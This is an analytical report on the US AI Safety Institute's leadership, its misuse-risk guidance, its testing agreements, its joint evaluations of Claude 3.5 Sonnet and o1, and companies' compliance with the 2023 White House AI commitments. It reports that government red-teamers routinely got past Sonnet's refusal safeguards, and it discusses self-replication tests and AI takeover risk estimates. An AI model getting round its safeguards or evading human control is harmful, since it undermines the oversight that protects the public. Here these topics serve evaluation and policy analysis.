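Russell, an anthropologist by training, had spent more than a decade managing government research programs, including some on measuring trust and improving intelligence analysis. His job was to shape the institute's strategy and explain it to outsiders. Campbell had run internal operations for 300 staff at the Economic Development Administration, another part of the Commerce Department. That experience may have been as useful as knowledge of AI, because the institute had to recruit most of its staff from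 scratch.

Reich and Latonero came from the part of the field more concerned with rights and present harms. Reich, on leave from Stanford, had written about technology and ethics and would bring in the views of civil society groups. Latonero had advised the UN's human rights office, helped with NIST's risk framework, and worked at the White House on the executive order.

The claim that "doomers" had taken over the institute was wrong as a description of its leadership. But counting seats understates the importance of Christiano, who was in charge of designing the tests, while Reich and Latonero mostly had to consult people and negotiate. A critic could accept that the leadership was varied and still say that the safety community had the job that mattered most for what the institute measured. The April announcement named no technical staff below the seven leaders.

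### Moves between the institute and the companies

Kelly left on February 5, 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office. Insurance Journal (2025) credited her with agreements under which OpenAI and Anthropic let the institute test models before release. She later joined Anthropic, where she leads its work on socially beneficial uses of AI.

Kelly's move was not typical of Biden's AI officials. Most of the senior ones went to universities and think tanks, and some to the AI industry, according to Pirate Wires. But her move shows why people worry about the revolving door, since an official who hopes to work for a company later has a reason to be lenient with it now. No public evidence suggests that Kelly was lenient, and she had less to offer a company because the institute had no power to block a product. A mild test report could still be valuable to a company that wants customers to trust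 its model.

Christiano had worked at OpenAI for years and, like Matheny, had been a trustee of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. He stepped down from the trust to join the institute and stayed through the change of president and the institute's renaming as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where he became a senior technical adviser.

In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company, while still advising CAISI. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he had joined the boards of both OpenAI and the nonprofit, but the foundation specified that he is a full member of its own board and only a non-voting observer on the company's. He also sits on the foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees safety practices across OpenAI.

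According to a footnote to the announcement, he will recuse himself, as a government adviser, from all OpenAI matters and all model evaluations. This broad recusal deals with the obvious conflict, in which a board member would be judging his own company's model or a rival's. But it keeps him from evaluating models, which is what the government hired him to do. Recusal also cannot erase what he already knows, so if he saw confidential information about other companies' models during his government work, OpenAI's competitors have to trust him not to use it.

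Christiano gave his reasons in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026). He now saw a meaningful risk that rapidly improving AI would lead to an irreversible loss of human control "in the very near term", and did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to reduce this risk to an acceptable level. He wrote that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices, and that outsiders should judge every developer by behavior they can verify.

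Two months later he put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10 percent (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). "I think they should stop that right now," he said of the AI companies' work on algorithms. The new figure is lower than the famous 50 percent but much more alarming, because it covers a single year and only one kind of catastrophe. His remarks also don't sound like those of someone who went easy on companies to win a board seat, though the seat still gives him a duty to the organization that controls one of them.

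In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI. The Next Web's *Head of America’s AI safety agency resigns after three months* and Straight Arrow News' *Third AI leader out in a year* both say that the administration pushed him out after four days over his ties to Anthropic, which was in a dispute with the Pentagon. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) says that the department picked someone else while Burns was still completing the formalities of starting the job, and that an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

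These cases are difficult because the people best able to test frontier models have usually learned how at the companies that build them. If the government refused to hire them, it would depend more on the companies' own accounts of their models. Recusals and waiting periods are a better answer, but a small office would struggle to do its work with many of its experts recused at once.

### Influence on the tests

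Christiano almost certainly had some influence on the institute's tests. The Commerce Department gave him the job of designing them, and the OpenAI Foundation credits him with work on evaluating frontier models and on ways to reduce their risks. But very little public evidence shows how much he influenced the tests compared with everyone else.

The institute's choice of testing subjects is poor evidence of Christiano's influence. The 2023 commitments and the executive order had set most of those subjects before he arrived, so the institute would probably have tested for biological and cyber dangers under a different head of AI safety as well.

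Christiano had more room to influence the testing methods, such as how much help testers gave a model before concluding that it could not do something. ARC Evals had corrected some of GPT-4's mistakes to avoid underestimating what it could do. If the institute's testers did something similar, they might have learned it from Christiano, but company researchers and the UK institute were working on the same problem. Showing his personal contribution would require internal test plans from before and after his arrival, or an account from the people who worked with him.

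The safety community's influence is easier to trace in the documents that came before the institute. Politico reported that RAND staff wrote drafts for section 4 of the executive order, which set NIST's tasks and the reporting threshold. Whoever took the job in April 2024 would have started from those tasks.

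## What the institute produced in 2024: guidelines, agreements and model tests

NIST had until July 26, 2024, to complete its main tasks under the 2023 order. It finished several of them on time, though other parts of the agency produced most of the documents. The institute's own contribution was guidance on the misuse of powerful models, which was still a draft when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

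### The order's task list

In late April 2024, just after the order's 180-day mark, NIST released four draft publications for comment and started a new measurement program, according to its *Department of Commerce Announces New Actions to Implement President Biden's Executive Order*. On July 26 it issued three final documents, a first draft from the institute, and Dioptra, a software package for testing how attacks affect AI systems. Orrick's *NIST, Department of Commerce announce new guidance to help AI developers* (2024) lists all five. Inside Global Tech's *Federal Agencies Continue Implementation of AI Executive Order* (2024) notes that the White House emphasized that the agencies had met the 270-day deadline.

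The table compares the order's tasks for NIST with what existed when the order ended.

| Task | Result | State in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Companion to the risk framework for generative AI | Generative AI profile | Final since July 2024 |
| Companion to the secure software framework | Guide to secure development of AI models | Final since July 2024 |
| Guidelines for red-teaming and for managing the risks of dual-use foundation models | The institute's guidance on misuse | Second draft |
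| Initiative on guidance and benchmarks for evaluating harmful abilities | Work under way | No final guidelines |
| Help with testing environments | Dioptra | Released in July 2024 |
| Plan for work on global AI standards | Plan | Final since July 2024 |
| Report on labeling and detecting AI-generated content | Report to the White House | Final by October 2024 |
| Guidelines for evaluating differential privacy, a way to publish statistics without exposing individuals | Guidelines | Draft |

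Only the misuse guidance carried the institute's name. NIST's fact sheet *Carrying Out Executive Order 14110 on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development* (2024) credits the agency's AI Innovation Lab, which is separate from the institute, with coordinating guidance under the order. The ACLU of Massachusetts (2025) published a list of NIST's work with the same division between finished and unfinished documents.

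The White House's claim about the deadline was therefore generous. The order had told NIST to establish red-teaming guidelines within 270 days, and on the last day it had only a first draft. NIST acknowledged that summer that it was still developing guidelines for evaluation and red-teaming. The leaders of the House Science Committee had warned in December 2023 that good tests could take years to develop, so the delay does not reflect very badly on a new office with few staff. But the order required companies to report the results of tests based on NIST's guidance, and NIST did not finish that guidance while the order was in force.

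### The guidance on misuse

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's July 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1), offers voluntary guidelines, mainly for the companies that first develop a model. It covers deliberate misuse, such as using a model to help make a biological weapon, attack computer systems, or generate sexual images of children or of real people without their consent. It does not cover bias or factual errors.

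The institute's guidance also leaves out harm that a model causes on its own, and deals only with harm that people do with a model. Yet the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which the institute repeated in full, includes models that could evade human control. This gap would surprise anyone who expected Paul Christiano, the institute's head of AI safety, to focus the institute on the danger of an AI takeover.

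The institute set out seven objectives:

1. Anticipate potential misuse.
2. Make plans for managing it.
3. Manage the risk that someone steals the model.
4. Measure the risk of misuse.
5. Make sure the risk is under control before releasing the model.
6. Collect information about misuse after release, and respond to it.
7. Be open about the risks and how the company manages them.

Each objective has several suggested practices, with detailed recommendations and a list of documents that could show others what the company did. The institute allowed companies to substitute other practices if they explained why these worked at least as well.

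#### Threat profiles and thresholds

Suppose a company plans a model that will be much better at programming than its current one. Before training starts, it would write threat profiles. Each profile names a kind of attacker, the abilities that attacker would use, and the malicious task the attacker would use them for. One profile might describe a criminal gang that uses the model to find software flaws and break into hospital networks.

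The company would estimate how much damage the gang could do, how often such gangs might try, and how much the model would help them beyond the tools they already have. It would also consider defenses unrelated to the model. If hospitals could reliably block this kind of attack, making it cheaper to attempt would matter less. To guess what the unbuilt model will be able to do, the company would compare it with similar existing models and note how uncertain the comparison is.

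Then the company would set a level of risk that it considers unacceptable for each profile. Choosing this threshold before training is useful because the company does not yet have a finished product and a launch date to protect. But the institute did not suggest any thresholds, and it let companies weigh a model's benefits against its risks and revise the thresholds later. NIST had left the same decision to companies in its 2023 risk framework.

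#### Theft

In 2023 the companies had promised to keep unreleased weights in a suitably secure environment, but the promise set no minimum standard. The institute advised companies to consider security when deciding whether to build a model at all. A company should combine its estimates of the model's dangerous abilities and the chance of theft, and if the result exceeds its threshold, it should "adjust or halt further development" until its security is good enough.

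For example, a model that could greatly help a hacker might be acceptable on a well-guarded server but not at a company where hundreds of employees can copy the weights. The recommendations cover insiders as well as outside attackers, and include hiring people to test security by trying to break in.

#### Red-teaming and release

The institute recommended starting with cheap, automated tests. If a model fails at a task easier than the dangerous one, it probably lacks the dangerous ability. If it succeeds, or the result is unclear, the company should run more realistic tests. Testers should give the model suitable tools and try to get the best performance out of it, since an attacker with a stolen copy would do the same.

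Red teams then try to get past the safeguards. Their failure is good evidence of safety only if they had a fair chance of succeeding. Under the July draft, a company should use independent outside experts who have incentives to succeed, tell them at least as much about the system as an attacker could learn, and protect them from legal action. Real attackers may have more time or money, so the company can compensate by giving the team extra access or an easier version of the task.

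The fifth objective fills the most serious gap in the 2023 commitments, which allowed a company to release a model despite alarming results. The institute advised companies to release a model only when the risk of misuse was within their tolerance, and otherwise to consider changing, delaying or canceling the release. It also suggested a margin of safety, because attackers keep finding new ways to misuse a model after its release. All of this was advice, and a company that followed it could still release a dangerous model if its tolerance for risk was high.

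Publishing a model's weights also counts as a release, and the institute warned that it can greatly limit a company's ability to monitor or stop misuse. The institute advised companies to watch for misuse after release, reward people who report flaws, and promise not to sue outside researchers who test the model in good faith. It also advised them to publish their test methods and results, except for details that would be dangerous to share.

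### Objections and the second draft

The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) objected that the institute was asking for more than was scientifically possible. SIIA wanted it to give technical guidance where it could and label the other practices "aspirational". It also complained that the draft treated all dual-use models alike. The first complaint was reasonable, because the institute itself had listed seven problems with measuring misuse risk, including a lack of good ways to test safeguards under real conditions, and then recommended that companies test their safeguards. Still, a company has to decide whether to release a model even if good tests don't exist, and a weak test with known limits is usually better than none.

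Developers who publish their models' weights cannot follow the sixth objective by monitoring downloaded copies for misuse, and they cannot rely on safeguards that users can remove. They would have to show that the model is safe enough without those safeguards, which is a much harder standard to meet. The AI Alliance, a group that IBM and Meta launched to promote open AI development, sent a detailed response in September 2024 and later wrote that NIST had adopted many of its recommendations.

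Several changes in the second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) would help developers of open models. The guidance now covers only marginal risk, meaning the risk that a model adds to what attackers can already do. The July draft had recommended that comparison but had not used it to define the scope of the whole document. A new section gives recommendations for others, including cloud providers, websites that host models, app stores and companies that adapt models, so that responsibility no longer falls almost entirely on the original developer.

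Marginal risk is a sensible measure for a single model, since withholding a model does little good if criminals can download one just as useful. It works less well for a series of models. If each of five new models makes an attack 10 percent easier than the one before, no single release looks alarming, but together they make the attack about 61 percent easier. The second draft lets developers count existing models among the tools attackers already have, so the baseline rises with every release.

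The second draft is also milder in several places. In July, the institute had recommended a risk threshold for every threat profile. In January, it asked companies to match their protections to the model's expected abilities and to "consider" their risk tolerance. Companies no longer had to rely on independent outside experts for red-teaming, since independence became one of several qualities to consider. If a company could not adequately manage the risk, it should decide whether to modify or delay the release, but canceling it was no longer listed as an option. The institute added "if necessary" to the heading on theft but kept its advice to halt development when security is too weak. It also acknowledged in a footnote that the science may not yet allow companies to meet some objectives fully, which partly meets SIIA's request.

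The guidance became much more specific about particular dangers, with new appendices on chemical and biological misuse and on cyber misuse. In October 2024 the institute had separately asked the public for information on the responsible development of AI models for chemistry and biology. Another appendix suggests releasing a model in stages, for example by letting people use it over the internet before publishing the weights. The institute also suggested that companies align their public reports with the 2023 White House commitments, among others.

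The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that wanted stronger safety rules, was also satisfied. In its *Comment on AISI's Second Draft* (2025), it praised the advice for the rest of the supply chain and the added detail on when to take each step, and noted that several changes matched its earlier suggestions.

NIST published the second draft on January 15, 2025, and invited comments until March 15. No final version came out under Biden. Trump revoked the order on January 20, but the guidance did not depend only on it, because the institute had also cited the National AI Initiative Act. In August 2025, an update to Werner's *New NIST Guide Addresses Misuse Risks of Dual-Use AI Models* (2024) still described the draft as an active project.

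### The agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI

Unlike writing guidance, testing required access to companies' models, which the institute had no power to demand. On August 29, 2024, it announced separate memoranda of understanding with Anthropic and OpenAI. The institute would receive access to their major new models before and after public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. It would also work with the companies on research into measuring and reducing risks, and planned to suggest safety improvements in cooperation with the UK institute.

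The UK institute tested a model before its US counterpart did. Anthropic let it test the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet before the model's release in June 2024, and it passed its results to the US institute, SC Media reported. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said he looked forward to the US institute testing the next model.

Access after release is valuable because testers typically have little time before a launch, and users keep finding new ways to get more out of a model for months afterward. Testing again with better methods could reveal problems or capabilities that the first round missed.

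Jackson (2024) pointed out in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* that the memorandums were not legally binding, and OpenAI has called its agreement voluntary. NIST's announcement mentioned no minimum testing period and no promise to delay a model if the institute found something alarming. A company could disagree with the institute's feedback and release the model anyway.

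Even so, the agreements gave Anthropic and OpenAI a standing testing arrangement with a particular public office, which could prepare its tests in advance, repeat them on the next model and compare the results. In 2023 the companies had promised to use "independent experts" of their own choosing, and had not promised the government access to any model. NIST presented the evaluations as building on both the order and the voluntary commitments.

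The agreements covered only two of the 16 companies that had made commitments to the White House. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon had no such agreement with the institute in 2024. More agreements followed in later years.

### The tests of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

The US and UK institutes published two joint evaluations in 2024. The first was of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released on October 22, and the second was of o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before it answers, released on December 5. The institutes gave each company their findings before the model's release. They published the Sonnet results four weeks after the model came out and the o1 results after 13 days. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* mentions the joint test of Sonnet, and OpenAI's safety report on o1 mentions the tests but leaves out the results.

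The institutes compared the upgraded Sonnet with its previous version and with two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1-preview. They compared o1 with the same models plus the upgraded Sonnet. Most of the tests used the same kind of loop that ARC Evals had used on GPT-4, with the model's commands running in an isolated virtual computer. The table gives the main scores from two NIST summaries, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, and from the technical reports behind them.

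| Test | Upgraded Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US: 40 public hacking challenges | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK: hacking challenges, non-expert level | 90% | 82% | 79% | 90% |
| UK: hacking challenges, apprentice level | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US: improving machine-learning models | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK: software engineering | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
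| UK: general reasoning | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

(The summary at the front of the o1 technical report puts o1 at 46 percent on apprentice-level hacking. Its detailed results and NIST's page both give 36 percent.)

#### Hacking

The hacking tests were capture-the-flag challenges, in which a contestant breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find a hidden string of text. The US institute used 40 challenges from public competitions. It gave each model ten attempts at every challenge and counted the challenge as solved if the model succeeded at least once. This rule is fair for hacking because an attacker can usually see whether an attempt has worked and, if not, try again.

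Many of the differences between models were tiny. Sonnet solved 13 of the 40 challenges and the best comparison model solved 14. The institutes reported a standard error with each score, which estimates how much the score might have changed with a different selection of challenges. For results that are simply pass or fail, it is roughly:

standard error ≈ √(p × (1 − p) ÷ N)

Here p is the share of challenges solved and N is the number of challenges. For Sonnet that gives √(0.325 × 0.675 ÷ 40), or about 7 percentage points, nearly three times the gap between the two models.

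According to the technical report on o1 by US AISI and UK AISI (2024), o1 solved 18 challenges, including every one that any comparison model solved and three cryptography challenges that none of them solved. It solved one of those three in all ten attempts and another in only one of ten. No model solved any of the 16 challenges that had taken the first human team more than 75 minutes.

The UK institute wrote 32 of its 47 challenges privately, so that models could not have seen the answers during training. Its experts rated the challenges by the skill a person would need to solve them. Almost all were rated for a "technical non-expert", such as a software engineer who knows little about security, or an "apprentice", who has worked in security for one to three years, so the test could show little about whether a model would help a skilled attacker. For Sonnet, UK testers also stepped in when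 the model got stuck, for example by describing the flaw it had missed, to find out how much human help it needed. This is closer to how a real attacker would use a model than a fully automatic test is.

#### Biology

The US institute tested the models on biology with 1,166 multiple-choice questions from LAB-Bench, a public set of questions on practical laboratory research, and compared them with experts with doctorates. In the technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) found that the model was well below the experts at planning molecular cloning, correcting laboratory protocols and reading scientific figures, but about as good at reading tables.

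On questions about DNA and protein sequences, Sonnet did much worse than the experts without tools, but slightly better than them with a programming environment and standard biology software. This was probably the most useful finding in the biology tests, because testing the model alone would have badly underestimated what a user with free software could get from it.

With the same kind of tools, o1 came close to the experts on the sequence questions. It matched them on the cloning questions when the testers asked each one 20 times and took the most frequent answer, though there were only 33 questions in that set. The institute rewrote some of the sequence questions so that o1 had to supply an answer rather than choose one. Its scores generally fell, which suggests that it had got some of the original questions right by ruling out wrong options. However, many of its wrong answers to the rewritten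 questions were off by one, such as 380 instead of 379.

The tests covered ordinary research skills and left out knowledge of biological weapons. The US institute wrote that it remained uncertain how o1's abilities translated into real-world risk, and that experiments comparing people's laboratory work with and without AI help would give a better answer. The UK institute did not publish its biology findings, possibly for good security reasons, so outsiders could check only the less sensitive half of the work.

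#### Software and AI development

The third group of tests measured how well the models could help build other software and AI. In the US test, a model received nine problems, such as training a program to recognize sea creatures in underwater photographs, and tried to improve on a simple starting solution to each. A score of 0 percent meant no improvement, and 100 percent meant matching the best human result.

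Sonnet scored 57 percent in November. When the US institute tested it again in December as a comparison for o1, no comparison model, including Sonnet, scored above 49 percent. Sonnet's score on the UK's apprentice-level hacking challenges rose from 36 to 46 percent, and it solved one more of the 40 public challenges than before. Because the model was the same each time, the differences must come from chance or from changes in the tests. A ten-point gap between two models in the table may therefore mean very little.

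#### Safeguards

For Sonnet only, both institutes tested whether they could get around the safeguards that stop a model from answering harmful requests. The US institute used publicly known methods and succeeded in most cases. The UK institute, which also had private methods, routinely succeeded. NIST noted that earlier research had found the same weakness in other AI systems, and that a company can have protections beyond those built into a model. The finding still matters for a company that relies on a model's refusals to prevent people from using its dangerous abilities.

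#### What the institutes could conclude

Both technical reports warn against treating the results as a sign that a model is safe or fit for release. The institutes had limited time and spent much less on each task than a human doing the work would have cost, so the models might have done better with more attempts. The version of o1 they received often made mistakes when calling tools and formatting its answers. The testers adjusted their software to help it recover, but a better version of o1 might have scored higher. The version they tested also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public release.

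ARC Evals had faced much the same problem with its early versions of GPT-4. The institutes had more staff and more tests, and they published their methods and scores in far greater detail, so readers can see how unstable some of the scores were. But they published no test of self-replication, although the 2023 commitments listed it as a subject for red-teaming. Their tests of software and AI development were the closest substitute.

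The overall finding was that both models were mostly on a par with those already available. This was somewhat reassuring, because it suggested that neither release would suddenly give attackers much more help than they already had. But the finding concerns marginal risk, and it has the weakness described above.

### The memorandum, the taskforce and the network

On October 24, 2024, Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that gave the institute the formal role it lacked under the 2023 order. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, this made the institute the center of the whole government's approach to testing advanced models, with a mandate to work with the intelligence agencies. The memorandum also required the institute to issue guidance on testing dual-use foundation models and managing their risks, which gave the misuse guidelines a second basis in a presidential directive.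 It did not give the institute power over the companies, and a later president could withdraw the memorandum as easily as the order.

The institute needed other agencies because, as it acknowledged in its misuse guidance, information about some dangers is closely guarded and few people have the expertise to judge them. Specialists from the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency helped with the hacking challenges in the test of o1, and others from the National Institutes of Health and the Department of Homeland Security helped with biology. In November 2024 the Commerce Department set up a permanent group for this kind of cooperation, the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, chaired by the institute. The Defense and Energy Departments were also members.

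Raimondo announced an international network of AI safety institutes at a summit in Seoul in May. The Commerce and State Departments jointly planned and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco in November, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Safety Institute* page. The members wanted to share information and move toward common or compatible tests. The two joint evaluations show that they were still far from having such tests. In the same month, the upgraded Sonnet solved 32.5 percent of the American hacking challenges and 90 percent of the easier British ones, and there was no common scale for comparing the two figures.

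## Whether the companies kept their 2023 promises

The institute tested models from two of the companies that had signed the White House commitments, but no government office checked whether all 16 signatories kept them. The fullest outside attempt to check is an August 2025 study by Wang and colleagues, four researchers at Brown, Harvard and Stanford, which found public evidence for a little over half of what the companies had promised. The leading developers did fairly well, but most of the others did not. Hardly any company had published enough about the security of its model weights for an outsider to judge.

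### How the study worked

The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the White House's own wording. The red-teaming commitment, for example, became three indicators: whether a company red-teams models with its own staff, whether it brings in outside experts, and whether the tests cover every risk on the White House's list. With 16 companies, that made 480 scores. A company earned a point if documents it had published by December 31, 2024, showed that it had met the indicator. The researchers did not count leaks, press reports or outside analysis.

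Two of the researchers independently scored all 480 items and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The whole team then settled the other 117 by discussion. Two people who each said yes at random to about half the items would agree about 50 percent of the time, so the scorers got roughly halfway from chance to perfect agreement. Wang and colleagues attributed much of the disagreement to the vague wording of the commitments.

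The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (76.7) and Microsoft (73.3). Each of these four companies is one indicator apart from the next, and the scorers had initially disagreed on about seven indicators per company, so the order of the four means very little. Apple came last with 13.3 percent, or four points out of 30, but it had signed only five months before the cutoff.

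Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, against 44.6 percent for those that signed in September. The date itself probably explains little of this gap, since Inflection signed in July and scored only 36.7 percent, less than IBM, Nvidia, Salesforce and Cohere, which all signed in September. The other six July signatories are the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, and they averaged 74.4 percent. The study reports high scores for early signatories and for Forum members as separate findings, but the two groups are nearly identical, and both findings reflect that the big AI developers publish more about safety than the other companies do.

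The study's detailed tables show how the points were spread across the commitments.

| 2023 commitment | Points awarded | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Red-team new models | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| 2. Share information on risks | 33 of 64 | 52% |
| 3. Guard unreleased weights | 11 of 48 | 23% |
| 4. Reward outsiders who report flaws | 11 of 32 | 34% |
| 5. Watermark AI sound and images | 59 of 64 | 92% |
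| 6. Publish reports on new models | 72 of 112 | 64% |
| 7. Research societal risks | 35 of 64 | 55% |
| 8. Help with society's greatest challenges | 17 of 48 | 35% |

(These add up to 255 points, or 53.1 percent, one point short of the reported average.)

The score for watermarks is high partly because eight companies received all four points for having flagship models that do not produce sound or images. Amazon received one point for the same reason. Together, these make up 33 of the 59 points. Companies that do make such models still averaged about 84 percent, so the industry's record on watermarks was good. But the automatic points inflate some companies' total scores. Without them, Inflection would have seven points out of a possible 26, or 27 percent.

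### Red-teaming

Seven companies earned the point for internal red-teaming and eight for external red-teaming, but only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for covering every listed risk. Companies most often left out self-replication and the effects of connecting a model to tools. The researchers found no evidence that Amazon or Meta tested for either, and Google's red-teaming did not cover tools. Microsoft's testing framework omitted self-replication, although ARC Evals had tested GPT-4 for it before the companies made their promises.

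Anthropic probably deserved the credit, because the scorers note in their tables that it had published evaluations of autonomous replication. Where they justify the credit itself, they mention national security, weapons, and trust and safety, but neither self-replication nor tools.

A journalist's check in mid-2024 had found some of the same gaps. In Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies, said that Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test for self-replication. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company did not test for it specifically but did assess autonomous cyber capabilities, which could be considered a precursor. The spokesperson largely conceded the point, because a model that is bad at hacking could still copy itself if it had the money to rent a server.

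A company could do red-teaming and still score zero for it in the study. Salesforce reported 19 internal exercises and two external ones, but scored zero because it did not describe them in enough detail.

Some of the points also rest on weak evidence. Cohere, Nvidia, Scale AI and Stability AI earned the external red-teaming point only for taking part in the public event at DEF CON in August 2023, the month before they signed the commitments. The event tested existing systems, but the commitment covers new releases. Only Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had other public evidence of external red-teaming that satisfied the scorers.

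Full marks were weak evidence of thorough testing. OpenAI earned all three red-teaming points, mainly for its safety report on o1. Transformer recounted a Washington Post story that OpenAI had rushed its internal tests of an earlier model, GPT-4o, to finish them in a week. A whistleblower told the Post that staff had planned the launch party before they knew whether the model was safe to release. The study excluded press reports and scored a different model, so the story could not affect OpenAI's result. Testing for only a week might not have counted as a breach anyway, because the commitment set no minimum time.

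### Security of the model weights

The study gives two averages for this commitment, 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results section of the published version. The difference comes from Palantir, which received all three points by default because, as far as the scorers knew, it did not develop frontier models. With those points the total is 11 of 48, or 22.9 percent, and without them it is 8 of 48, or about 17 percent. The study also counts Palantir among the eleven companies that scored zero. The lower average is the better one to use because the default points are not evidence of any security measures.

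Five companies earned the other eight points. In the table, "no" means that the scorers did not find sufficient public evidence.

| Company | Security practices for weights | Program against insider threats | Access only for staff who need it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes | Yes | No |
| OpenAI | Yes | No | Yes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | Yes |
| Amazon | Yes | No | No |
| Google | No | No | Yes |

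Anthropic described controls that require two people to approve sensitive actions. OpenAI described a service that manages which employees can reach sensitive resources, including weights. Meta had said it intended to detect insider threats, but the researchers found no evidence that it had started. The promise covers the weights of Meta's flagship Llama models only until Meta publishes them.

Several companies nearly earned a point. Cohere limited access to its cloud systems and Inflection limited access to its data and code, but neither specifically mentioned model weights. IBM and Nvidia offered customers relevant security services but did not make clear that they used these services to protect their own models.

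Companies have a reasonable excuse for saying little about their defenses, because a detailed account could help a thief. Wang and colleagues acknowledged this but noted that at least one company had met each of the three indicators. A company can disclose that it has a program against insider threats without revealing how to get past it, so the risk of theft doesn't justify saying nothing at all.

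The low average is evidence of poor disclosure, but only weak evidence of poor security. A company could score zero despite excellent protection, or score two out of three with a well-written blog post while remaining easy for a foreign intelligence service to breach. The Commerce Department could better judge the companies' security from its 2024 survey, but their answers are confidential.

### The institute as evidence of compliance

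All 16 companies earned the point for joining a safety forum because they belonged to AISI's consortium, which the government created after 15 of them had signed the commitments. Membership did not earn them the separate point for sharing information about risks, because the researchers found no sign that members exchanged confidential information there. Seven companies earned that point, six of them through the Frontier Model Forum.

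Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point for sharing information with government, through their 2024 testing agreements with the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). Without AISI, no company would have earned this point, and the ten companies outside the Frontier Model Forum would have needed other evidence for the first point.

More than two companies probably gave the government confidential information, since companies also answered the Commerce Department's survey. But the survey was mandatory, so answering it would be poor evidence that a company kept a voluntary promise.

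### Public reports and bug bounties

The sixth commitment is the fairest one to judge from public documents because it was a promise to publish information. All 16 companies described what their models could do, and 15 listed inappropriate uses. Far fewer published material that would help outsiders judge a model's safety. Five companies reported safety evaluations that met the study's standard, five reported the results of adversarial testing, and only Anthropic and OpenAI did both.

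The scoring was sometimes inconsistent. Google earned a point for describing its model's limitations in a short section at the end of a technical report. OpenAI did not earn that point, though its safety report on o1 discussed several safety problems.

A more serious difficulty is that some companies may not have owed a report at all, because the White House texts covered only certain models. The researchers scored each company's flagship model without first checking whether it was covered. For Microsoft they chose Phi-4, a small model well behind the frontier. Read literally, the July text did not commit Microsoft to a safety report on that model.

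The study also scores bug bounties too harshly. The fourth commitment let companies either set up a new reward program or add AI to an existing one. The study scored these alternatives as two separate points, so Google and Meta, which had each added AI to an existing program, got only 50 percent. Eight of the 16 companies had done at least one of the two. By that measure, half kept the promise, compared with the reported average score of 34 percent.

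The programs may not have covered the right problems. Stein-Perlman told Transformer that the programs at Google, Microsoft and Meta excluded jailbreaks, ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. He also said that OpenAI's program excluded issues with its models. The study gave OpenAI both points and cited the company's 2023 announcement for each, so a later change in the program would not easily explain why the study and Stein-Perlman disagree.

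### What the promises changed

Even a perfect score would not show that the commitments had changed a company's behavior. The study has no comparison group of companies that never signed, and its search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, more than six months before the first commitments. OpenAI, for instance, announced its bug bounty in April 2023.

MIT Technology Review had run a simpler check in July 2024, on the first anniversary of the commitments. Its reporter Melissa Heikkilä asked the seven original signatories what they had done, and all but Inflection answered. According to Wang and colleagues, she found evidence of progress on red-teaming, watermarks and safety research, but less on information sharing, outside reporting of flaws, and public reports. They thought their own findings largely agreed with hers. But both checks relied mainly on what companies chose to disclose,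 so both could be wrong if a company misdescribed its practices.

Some companies judged themselves generously. Meta said it had kept its promise to share information by publishing material about its models, though that material was already public. Salesforce cited a bug bounty program without saying that it covered AI. Anthropic did better by setting up a web page that lists each of its voluntary commitments beside the actions it has taken. Wang and colleagues suggested that future commitments require something similar, such as a public report six months after signing.

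### Later scorecards

Newer assessments use different standards, so they cannot show whether the 2024 scores have gone up or down. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public evidence and company survey answers collected up to June 3, 2026. Four of the nine, counting Google DeepMind as Google, had made the 2023 commitments.

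| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Safety frameworks | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C+ | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | C- | D+ |

The experts ranked OpenAI slightly ahead on testing because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a variety of outside testers. They also wanted OpenAI to assess the risks of using a model internally before that use became widespread. The 2023 promise covered only public releases, so it did not require this assessment.

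The four signatories averaged 2.07 on the index's grade-point scale, and the other five companies averaged 0.64. The gap is only weak evidence that the promises worked, because the two groups differ in other ways. Three of the five non-signatories are Chinese, one is French, and the last is xAI, which Elon Musk launched the same month as the first commitments. The companies that signed were also probably more interested in safety to begin with.

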